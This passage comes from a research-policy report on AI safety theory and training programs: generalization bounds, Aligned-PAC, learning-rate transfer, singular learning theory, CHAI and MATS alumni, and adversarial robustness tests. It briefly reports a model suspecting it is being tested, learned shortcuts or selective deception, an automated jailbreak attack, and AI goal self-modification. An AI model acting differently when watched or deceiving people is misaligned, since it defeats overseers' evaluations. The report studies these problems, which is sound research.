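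The limitation matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and use a model to suggest changes. It is severe for chat models, because people who want a safe assistant care about its dialogue, while the bounds measure how well it predicts ordinary text. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the base versions because dialogue training made them worse at predicting such text.

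Later bounds have improved in other ways. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved bounds that tighten as the model and its training data grow together. During this growth, the ratio of weights to tokens stays constant, the loss varies less, and rounding the weights does less damage. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) needs a sample of only 200,000, but its bound for the smallest GPT-2 model is 14.8 bits, barely better than guessing. Researchers have also studied bounds for post-training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

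### When new data differ from the old

Even a perfectly tight bound would leave out much of what safety requires. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a program that learns to detect cows from pictures taken in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. A guarantee for pictures taken in grassy fields would be correct but wouldn't apply to pictures taken on a beach.

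A bound on average error can also hold while a model fails on every request of one kind. A model that mishandles 1% of requests may mishandle every request for help with a weapon, and an attacker will send only those. A robustness certificate, by contrast, covers the worst change to an input, but only for one input at a time.

It's easy to write down a bound for data from a different source:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + s

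Here s is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of cases, where a case is an input with its correct answer. If 2% of new cases are of a kind that never occurred before and the rest follow the old distribution, s is 0.02. A model with a 5% error rate on the old data then has an error rate of at most 7% on the new data.

To find s, an assessor would need examples from the model's future use, together with the right answers, and could then test the model on them instead of relying on the bound. Even with the examples, s is practically impossible to measure for long texts, because two samples from the same source would have almost no long text in common. If an AI agent can always tell a test from real use, the two sources don't overlap, so s is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected it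 was being tested is therefore a problem for any guarantee that rests on tests.

### Alignment as generalization to unseen requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that an ordinary PAC guarantee covers only one loss and one source of data. In October 2026 they proposed Aligned-PAC learning, which samples requirements as well as examples. A requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a source of situations 𝒟 and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution 𝒯, and the aim is to find a model h that minimises

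P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from 𝒟 > τ ]

where P is the probability over requirements drawn from 𝒯. In words, the model should violate as few requirements as possible.

They explain the purpose of the thresholds with self-driving cars that learn to imitate people. Suppose car A imitates human driving better than car B by 0.01 per situation on wide, empty roads, but B does better by 10 in a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 situations. A is still better on average, by about 0.009, although it is much more dangerous. If avoiding the hazard is a separate requirement, A fails it, and better driving on empty roads can't make up for that.

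The strongest results concern checking a finished model. An assessor draws requirements at random, tests the model on fresh situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. The assessor needs 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 tests, to rule out with 95% confidence a model that violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1 (on a scale where losses run from zero to one). The number of tests doesn't depend on the model's size, because the model was fixed before the test. But if developers change the model after seeing the results, they need new requirements. A model that only just meets a requirement can fail by chance.

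Lowering the tolerated share of violations from 5% to one in a million raises the number of requirements from 120 to about six million. The method is therefore practical for common faults but not for very rare ones, unless someone gives the rare ones more weight in 𝒯.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a misalignment gap as the model's average squared violation over all requirements minus the same average over the requirements used in training. Their simplest method estimates the gap to within 0.1, at 95% confidence, from 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 situations. A more efficient method relies mostly on quick, rough checks and tests only a few requirements thoroughly. Halving the permitted error then requires about four times as many situations instead of eight, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

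Training a model to meet the requirements is much harder. The paper's method repeatedly trains a new model, giving more weight to requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. The proof assumes that a single model could satisfy practically all the requirements by some margin, and that training finds a good model for every set of weights. With 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds of training. Fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody could train a frontier model even a hundred times. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It is still an open problem how many requirements a learner must train on before it will also meet unseen ones, and the paper notes that existing measures of complexity are often too loose even for ordinary learning.

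The guarantee assumes that someone can draw requirements from 𝒯, but no list of everything people want exists. A developer could have an AI system write requirements, but the guarantee would then apply to the kind of requirements that system tends to write. If it never writes one about admitting mistakes, a model that hides its mistakes can pass every test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and warn that the system writing the requirements may share blind spots with the model under test. The approach therefore replaces the unknown difference between old and new data with an unknown difference between the written requirements and what people want. Still, holding back whole requirements during training, not just examples, is a sensible precaution even without the theorems.

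### From proofs to safety tests

Generalization bounds have reached the third step of the adoption scale because university researchers have calculated them for GPT-2 and LLaMA2. The LLaMA2 work is not evidence that Meta uses such bounds, since all the experiments took place at New York University and the one co-author of Lotfi's who was affiliated with Meta only advised.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sony AI, builds a statistical guarantee into safety training. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. After training, the language model must pass a statistical test of whether its harm stays within a set limit. The researchers tried this on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The test would still miss harmful answers that the scoring model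 rates as harmless.

Safety classifiers are probably the easiest place for developers to start using generalization bounds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives bounds for models that judge another model's outputs, and its approach is close to the way developers already adapt such judges. It notes that filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard typically come without formal guarantees. The theory suits filters better than chat models because a filter only has to sort texts into categories, and people can label examples for it. But the bound, like ordinary tests of a filter, would not cover new kinds of attack.

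## Theories of how training shapes what a model learns

A generalization bound has to hold for almost any set of training examples, which is partly why such bounds are so loose. Other theorists have given up that guarantee and try to predict what usually happens when someone trains a network.

In an April 2026 review, Simon and colleagues call this project "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. These theorists hope to calculate a network's error, or the broad course of its training, without following every weight, much as a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They prefer accurate predictions about average cases to rigorous bounds on the worst cases, which attackers look for.

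### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to expect a theory of how training shapes what a model learns. One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. If neurons only multiply and add, without a nonlinear function such as max(0, z), the equations show that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

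Another approach is to imagine a network whose width, the number of neurons in each layer, is infinite. If the designer scales the last layer's weights in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the other weights hardly move in training, and the network never changes how it represents the data internally. If the designer instead scales them in proportion to one over the width, the other weights have to move further, and the network learns new features.

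Researchers have also found simple laws by experiment. A model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. A less familiar law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½hw², where h is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. If η is 0.1, each step halves the distance to the minimum when h is 15, but increases it by half when h is 25. The distance grows whenever h is above 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising. Above 2/η, the weights oscillate more and more widely, and the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Theorists have no good explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first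 place.

The fourth reason is that theorists can separate the effects of some training settings, such as learning rate and width. The fifth is that very different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Whether two models also represent the world alike depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

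This evidence makes partial theories plausible, but a complete theory is much further off. Nobody can yet use the data and a network's design to reliably predict how fast its error will fall as the network grows.

Sceptics object that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that many more people now work on the problem. They reply to the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part of training can be useful without a theory of the whole model. They expect people to remain involved in this research even as AI systems contribute more to it, and argue that human overseers will need a theory they can understand.

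A more serious objection for safety is that a theory of weights may never explain a model's goals and behaviour, which are what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their work to physics, the study of a model's goals to psychology, and mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering trained networks) to the biology that connects the two.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

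Theory plays little part in the daily work of training models, as Simon and colleagues concede, but it has helped to set learning rates. Too low a rate wastes computing power, and too high a rate makes training unstable. A developer can try twenty rates on a small model but not on a very large one. Under the standard scheme, the best rate falls as a model's width grows, so tests on small models are misleading.

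The maximal update parameterization, or µP, is a set of rules that keeps the best setting nearly constant. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) summarises it, a hidden layer of width d gets

variance of initial weights = 1/d

learning rate = η_base/d

where η_base is a number that the developer finds on a small model.

Suppose tests at width 256 show that the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004. At width 8,192, which is 32 times as large, the rule gives 0.004/32 = 0.000125.

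A neuron multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If each input is about 1 in size, the change in this sum depends on how far each weight moves. Adam, a common training algorithm for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and the effects of these changes tend to add up rather than cancel. The initial weights are random, so their contributions to the sum partly cancel, and they can be larger than the changes.

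| | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical initial weight under µP | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Learning rate under µP | 0.004 | 0.000125 |
| Change in the neuron's sum per step under µP | About 1 | About 1 |
| Change if the learning rate stays at 0.004 | About 1 | About 33 |

Universities and companies share the credit, though the usable technique came largely from industry research. Around 2018, academics found the underlying scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu, then at Microsoft, turned it into general rules for deep networks, and the paper that demonstrated the transfer to large models had co-authors at OpenAI.

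*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensive use of µP in ordinary language models and experiments with mixture-of-experts models. Developers have to work out new rules when they change a model's design. Chickering, Wang and colleagues did this in *GQA-μP* (2026) for grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory in language models. Several of them work at the chip company Cerebras or at an institute for large models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. µP has reached at least the third step of the adoption scale. OpenAI's part in the research makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that a frontier developer has used µP.

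The rules are less reliable than the example suggests. In experiments described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Lingle confirmed that the transfer works but found it sensitive to details of the network's design. Other research suggests that the transfer helps mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

The theory may also get too much credit. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) found that with AdamW, a version of Adam, nearly all of µP's advantage over the standard scheme comes from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. As the width grows, µP lowers the learning rate in the hidden layers but not in the embedding layer. An engineer could make that change without knowing the rest of the theory.

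µP makes training cheaper. This may free computing power for safety tests, but the developer could equally use that power to train a bigger model, and µP provides no information about whether that model will behave well.

### Measuring the complexity of a solution

Singular learning theory is more directly concerned with what a model learns. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like

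ε^λ

If a model with two weights, u and v, has loss u² + v², the settings within ε of the minimum loss form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10.

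Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A low λ therefore means that the solution depends on few precisely set weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that estimates of λ can distinguish models with similar training losses, so λ may be useful for finding differences that ordinary scores miss.

Watanabe's theory mostly describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it with each example. After n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest free energy:

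F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss and log is the natural logarithm. Accuracy matters more as n grows, because nL grows faster than λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.0001 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 50. The learner prefers the simple solution as long as

0.0001n < 50 log n

With one million examples, the simple solution has a penalty of 100 for lower accuracy and an advantage of 691 for simplicity, so it is strongly preferred. With 100 million examples, the penalty is 10,000 and the advantage only 921, so the complex solution is preferred. The preference changes at about eight million examples.

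### The argument about alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment depends on understanding how data shape a model's internal structure. Two networks can score equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods, including instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO, work by changing what the model learns from. Developers who use them program the model indirectly, knowing little about how the data shape its internal structure or how that structure produces behaviour.

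The free-energy formula gives a specific reason for concern that a model could learn a shortcut instead of the intended behaviour, even if the training data are perfect. The intended behaviour would then have the lowest possible loss, but it may require many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that fits nearly all the data may require far fewer precise weights, so the model could learn the shortcut until it has been trained on enough examples.

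Eight million examples is very few for a language model, but safety often depends on rare situations. Suppose the two solutions in the calculation differed only in a situation that occurs once in 100 million examples, and the intended solution's loss there was lower by 1. Their average losses would then differ by 0.00000001, and the shortcut would keep its advantage up to about 128 billion examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone also gives up some accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

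The argument's weak point is its assumption that the bad solution is simpler. The formula favours solutions with low λ, however the model behaves. If a model needs fewer precisely set weights to be honest with everyone than to deceive only some people, the same bias towards simplicity helps alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the calculation as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how often training produces dangerous shortcuts.

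They also answer two objections to their wider argument. The first is that trial and error has worked so far. They reply that early engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents. The comparison is reasonable, but it also suggests that the theory may come only after the accidents. The second objection is that nobody can understand such large models. They point to recognisable structures interpretability researchers have found, but admit that safety may require more understanding than people can achieve.

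### Experiments on language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Researchers estimate it by drawing random weight settings near the trained ones, with a preference for settings that keep the loss low:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained model)

β helps set how strongly the draws favour a low loss. If the solution constrains more directions, random changes do more damage and the estimate is higher.

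*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested the estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models with published versions saved during training. In theory, a model with a higher λ needs more precise weights. The researchers rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, the precision needed increased linearly with estimated λ over much of training, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

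The fit is impressive, but both quantities rise during training, so some of the correlation may come from this shared trend. The researchers also left some saved versions out of the fits. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the geometry of the loss could show which parts of a model do a particular job. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, and a task in which the model must close nested brackets in the right order. By altering and switching off parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 parts as a circuit for the task. When they removed the information that this circuit keeps about open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same amount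 of random information hardly changed accuracy.

They then measured all 144 parts at 154 points in training. Changes in the curvature of the loss around a part had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the model relied on that part. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's figures with the median for all parts, so curvature mostly followed a trend across the whole model. At the end of training, ranking the parts by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

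Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer described the trained model's immediate surroundings. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. Curvature is an older and simpler measure, so it's unclear how much λ adds in practice.

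Other experiments trace a model's internal structure back to its training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities, which measure how a small change in the data mix would affect part of a model. In a small language model, giving some training tokens more or less weight changed how the induction circuit formed. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts that the same continuation will follow. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that similar methods also apply to reinforcement learning, where a designer could vary the reward or the starting situations. If these methods work on large models, developers could choose training data partly for the internal structure it produces.

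### Bayesian learners and gradient descent

Developers train models with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step along one path from a random starting point. A Bayesian learner would instead update a probability for every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent may never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer, or it may reach a worse one and stay there. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats the relation between the two kinds of learning as a central open question.

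Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that training and Bayesian learning can give different results, but point to an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which they behaved similarly. Small transformers were trained to continue numerical patterns given in a prompt, which they could do by learning a general method or by memorizing the training patterns. They first approached the general method, which had a lower estimated λ, and later moved to memorization, which had a higher one. A Bayesian learner would also shift from the general method to memorization as it received more examples.

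In this case the simpler solution also worked on new problems, so the early preference for simplicity helped. The experiment supports the analogy between training steps and examples, but one small case can't establish that λ predicts what gradient descent will do in a large model.

Learning mechanics offers a competing explanation. Simon and colleagues report that gradient descent on all the data at once behaves much like a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, and that the learning rate helps set the penalty's strength. This would also favour broad valleys in the loss, and it follows from the algorithm that developers use. But a curvature penalty differs from a preference for low λ, because λ depends on how many directions the solution constrains. Experiments in which the two theories predict different solutions would be more informative than further cases in which they predict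 the same one.

Estimates of λ are on the third step of the adoption scale, and no frontier developer visibly uses them. The UK's AISI has shown more interest. It funded the compression study, and one of its researchers developed the theory behind it.

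## Trained researchers as a result of the programs

Frontier developers have not visibly adopted most of the techniques described so far, but some of the people who worked on them have gone to work at those companies. A program whose techniques nobody uses can still be useful if it made researchers better at safety work or led them to start it sooner.

A paper mostly records what worked, but its author also remembers what she tried first, which assumption caused the most trouble and which results looked too good to be true. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pick it up by working alongside others and can't fully write it down. It spreads when somebody hires the person who has it, which is one reason Salter and Martin count skilled graduates among the benefits of research. In CHAI's September 2020 progress report, Russell writes that the center's graduate students value the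 informal side of their training, such as mentoring and disagreeing with one another, even more than the courses and seminars.

Researchers can also retain the judgement they learned from a method after they stop using it. Someone who has spent years on the off-switch game knows to ask what a machine will do if its beliefs about people are wrong. That question applies just as well to a language model that wasn't trained with assistance games, so a company that hires this researcher gains someone who knows to ask it, even if the company never uses the off-switch game.

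### Where CHAI's doctoral students went

The table covers 17 doctoral students for whom CHAI gives a destination. It draws on the 2020 report, Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), the May 2023 report and the alumni section of CHAI's *Our People*, an undated web page. It leaves out postdocs, engineers and other staff.

| Doctoral student | Years | Destination in a dated report | Role on the undated page |
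|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford (2020) | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Waymo, then Princeton (2020) | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Facebook for a year, then MIT (2020) | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | DeepMind (2020) | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise (2022) | Research scientist, Cruise |
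| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech (2022) | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Stanford (2022) | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI (2023) | Founder, FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | DeepMind (2023) | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Not given | Postdoc, Berkeley (2023) | Research fellow, CHAI |
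| Andrea Bajcsy | Not given | Professor, Carnegie Mellon (2023) | – |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | – | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | – | Research scientist, Meta |
| Lawrence Chan | Not given | – | Technical staff, METR |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | – | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | – | Technical staff, OpenAI |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | – | Research manager, MATS |

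Five of the 17 went to frontier developers, if Meta counts as one. Another five went to AI safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, the research groups FAR AI and METR, and MATS, which runs short research fellowships. Five went to universities and two to other companies.

These figures probably make CHAI's record look better than it is. They include at most 15 of the roughly 25 doctoral students it had in 2020. An alumni page can easily omit people who left the field, and the 2020 report deliberately featured alumni whom CHAI expected to contribute a lot. The page is also out of date in places. Hadfield-Menell's entry, for example, still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming.

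CHAI did not do all of the training either. When it opened in 2016, Sadigh was four years into a five-year doctorate in another group, and Hadfield-Menell, Fisac, Shah and Gilbert had also started their doctorates.

These researchers often moved away from the techniques they had studied. Hadfield-Menell was first author of the original papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. According to CHAI, he was the first person it knew of to get a faculty job at a major university after a job talk focused on misalignment. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper on measuring and discouraging the changes that recommender systems cause in users' preferences. Milli, who led the study of obedient robots, later measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. Chan co-wrote a 2019 paper on assistance games and then joined METR to evaluate language models. Shah helps run safety research at Google DeepMind.

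Gleave stayed closer to his original subject. As a student, he showed that an opponent could defeat a trained agent by behaving almost at random. He then helped find the silly strategy that beat superhuman Go programs, and he founded FAR AI to continue this kind of research.

### Founders and students of the other programs

Zico Kolter is the clearest example of a researcher who took a role at a company that has not visibly adopted his techniques. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, helped develop convex relaxations and randomized smoothing. In 2023 he helped create an automated attack that finds character strings that make a chat model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024, and the next month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release.

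Kolter was already an established researcher when he began this work, so his appointment is better evidence of how a program benefits its founders than of how it trains researchers. His student Jeremy Cohen is a better example of training. Cohen was first author of the smoothing paper and later led the 2021 experiments on sharpness. The certified robustness program therefore helped train someone who made one of the main discoveries in learning mechanics.

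Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote one of the 2018 papers on convex relaxations as a doctoral student at Stanford. He became a professor at Berkeley and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

Tom Everitt was interested in agents' incentives before his 2019 paper at DeepMind. In 2016, according to CHAI, he and Filan were among four researchers who worked out when an advanced AI would rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. They found that it would keep its goals if and only if it foresaw the consequences of changing them and judged those by its current goals.

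### Did the programs train these people or select them?

Able people who already worried about AI might have entered the field without any of these programs. Comparing a program's graduates with everyone else can't settle this, because

observed difference = effect of training + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose 80% of a program's graduates work on AI safety ten years later, compared with 30% of the applicants it rejected, a difference of 50 percentage points. If 65% of the graduates would have worked on AI safety without the program, training accounts for only 15 of those points.

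CHAI's records include some researchers whose interest in AI safety began elsewhere and others whose interest began in its courses. Shah switched from programming languages to AI safety and joined CHAI after he had become convinced that the problem was important, so CHAI can be credited with some of his skills but not with his motivation. Steven Wang, a research engineer, became interested through a career guide. Fisac's interest began with a course that Russell taught in 2016, and Russell names Milli as another student who became interested through CHAI's courses.

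Berkeley's admissions committee has also noticed more applicants who mention CHAI by name. These applicants chose the subject before CHAI taught them anything, but CHAI may still have helped by giving them a place to study it, particularly if they would otherwise have studied something else.

In a survey, a little over half of the participants in CHAI's 2020 workshop reported that it had led them to change their work significantly. But CHAI had invited people recommended by earlier participants, so many may have been ready to change direction anyway.

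The fairest test would compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a later difference between them would mostly be due to the program. Even with 100 people in each group, about half of them working in safety, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. CHAI took in a record six doctoral students in the autumn of 2020 and at that rate would need about 17 years to fill one group, so several universities would have to pool their admissions records. Researchers could also compare students who entered Berkeley's AI laboratory in the same year and joined different research groups, as long as they recorded the students' interests on arrival.

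Even if a program clearly improved a researcher's training, it would not deserve credit for the full value of hiring them, because someone else would usually have taken the job. If DeepMind had not hired Shah, it would have hired another researcher, so the program can be credited only with the difference between Shah's work and what that person would have done. This objection is weaker for Gleave, who created his own position by founding an organisation, though someone else might have founded a similar one.

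Researchers whose techniques went unused do not seem to have had worse careers for it. Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Milli and Fisac all worked on assistance games, and all four found excellent positions. Companies adopted preference learning, but there is no similar list of graduates from the groups behind it, so the two sets of careers can't be compared directly. MIT and DeepMind also made their offers to Hadfield-Menell and Shah by 2020, before anyone could know whether assistance games would be used in a chat model.

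These careers alone can't show whether researchers carry their judgement from one method to the next or whether CHAI simply picked talented people who would have succeeded anywhere, because we would expect the same careers in either case.

### Fellowships that take months

A doctorate is a slow way to train a safety researcher. Gleave and Toyer each took about six years to finish theirs, while the MATS fellowship lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026 and lasts ten in autumn, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS now runs three groups of fellows a year and pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor, often from a frontier developer.

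In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows in four years. They have co-written more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations in total. About 80% of former fellows work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded new organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. An earlier notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gives the same percentages, but only for people who had finished before 2025, and reports that more than 200 former fellows worked at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AISI.

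These figures come from recruitment notices, and "working in AI safety" can mean several things. The more detailed *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on for further research after the main program. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working on AI safety full-time. This matches the sum of the 33% doing independent research, the 22% pursuing a doctorate and the 6%, or about two people, with jobs at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Five months is a short time to find a job, so the later 80% may well be accurate, but the 61% included many people who did not yet have a job at a safety organisation.

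MATS is also very selective, making roughly 120 offers for the summer of 2026 from about 2,200 applicants, or one for every 18. Many of those 120 would probably have done well without it. MATS could measure how much difference it made much more easily than CHAI could, because its mentors rank their applicants and put the next ones on a waiting list. If it tracked the last people to receive offers and the first who did not, it could have a useful sample within a few years.

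In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered a MATS survey about what they thought they had gained. Participation was voluntary, and those who replied were probably more successful than average. Greater research or technical skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three together received more than twice as many mentions as skill. A reference can benefit a capable person by getting her hired sooner, but it doesn't make her better at research.

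Short fellowships are a serious alternative to doctorates for questions that a mentor has already posed. Twelve weeks is enough to run an experiment but rarely enough to discover that a promising theory rests on a bad assumption. The fellowships also depend on longer training elsewhere. Filan came to MATS from a doctoral program at Berkeley, and more than a fifth of the fellows in the 2024 extension went on to doctorates. If universities stopped producing experienced researchers, MATS would eventually have trouble finding mentors.

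### What universities lose

Each graduate who joins a company also leaves universities with one fewer potential supervisor. CHAI had nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students in 2020, or nearly three students per investigator. If a doctorate takes six years, each investigator produces a new graduate roughly every two years. When a company hires someone who would have become a professor, the field may therefore lose four or five trained researchers per decade of her career. The loss is smaller if those students find another supervisor, or if she trains junior colleagues at the company.

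Companies can also hire the supervisors. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" and advised several of the people in the table, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Such moves aren't always permanent. Pieter Abbeel, another co-author, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and has been a Berkeley professor since 2008.

Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of people with AI-related doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023, a much larger share than two decades earlier. In CHAI's table, seven of the 17 people (41%) work for companies, although CHAI's choice of whom to list may explain part of the gap.

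It is less clear whether the flow to industry is still growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, industry's share stayed flat, and all of the growth went to academia. Taken literally, these claims conflict. Suppose 70 of 100 graduates went to industry in 2022. If the share was still 70% when the total reached 122, industry took about 15 of the 22 extra graduates. If all 22 went to academia, industry's share fell to 57%.

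The Computing Research Association found that industry was still the most common destination for new doctoral graduates in computing as a whole. The departments it tracks awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, but 15% fewer students started one than the year before. Universities and companies will therefore have fewer new graduates to hire in about six years.

The loss of an independent critic is harder to count. A researcher at a frontier developer can study its models directly and warn colleagues before a release, but her employer has a say in what she publishes, and she has a financial interest in its success. Cullen and colleagues could call certificates "security theater" without worrying about a product that relied on them. The five people in CHAI's table who joined safety organisations avoid some of this conflict because they don't work for a company whose frontier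 models they might need to criticise, though most of them no longer train doctoral students either.

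## Shared concepts, definitions and tests as a result of the programs

A researcher can influence a company without working there if its staff adopt her definitions or tests. This influence is easy to overstate, because a company can add a new term to its documents without changing what it does. The concept matters more if it changes what the company measures or decides.

Five ideas connected with the programs are used widely enough that their spread can be checked. They are stating an attacker's abilities in advance, reward hacking, whether a machine will let people switch it off, instrumental incentives, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

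### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The idea predates machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. By 2006 academics were applying threat models to learning systems. Robustness researchers later precisely defined the changes an attacker may make and introduced much more demanding tests.

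If a defence rounds every brightness value in a picture before the network processes it, a tiny change to the picture usually has no effect on the output. An attack that relies on calculating which direction of change increases the error then fails, and the defence seems perfect. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction as if the rounding weren't there, then use the result on the real system. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, from MIT and Berkeley, examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding this direction. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

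Adapting an attack to each defence takes skill and time. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen automated much of this work with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts a picture as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Using several attacks can reveal errors that any one of them would miss. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and one attack changes 300 of those answers while another changes 350, its accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 55% under the second. If 200 of the changed answers are the same for both attacks, its accuracy under the two together is 45%.

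Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. They measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The models were the same as before, so the difference came from the change in test. They then set up RobustBench with colleagues at Princeton and EPFL in Switzerland. This public ranking uses AutoAttack as its standard test and offers many of the ranked models for download. It excludes some types of defence, such as those that add randomness, because a standard attack can make them look stronger than they are.

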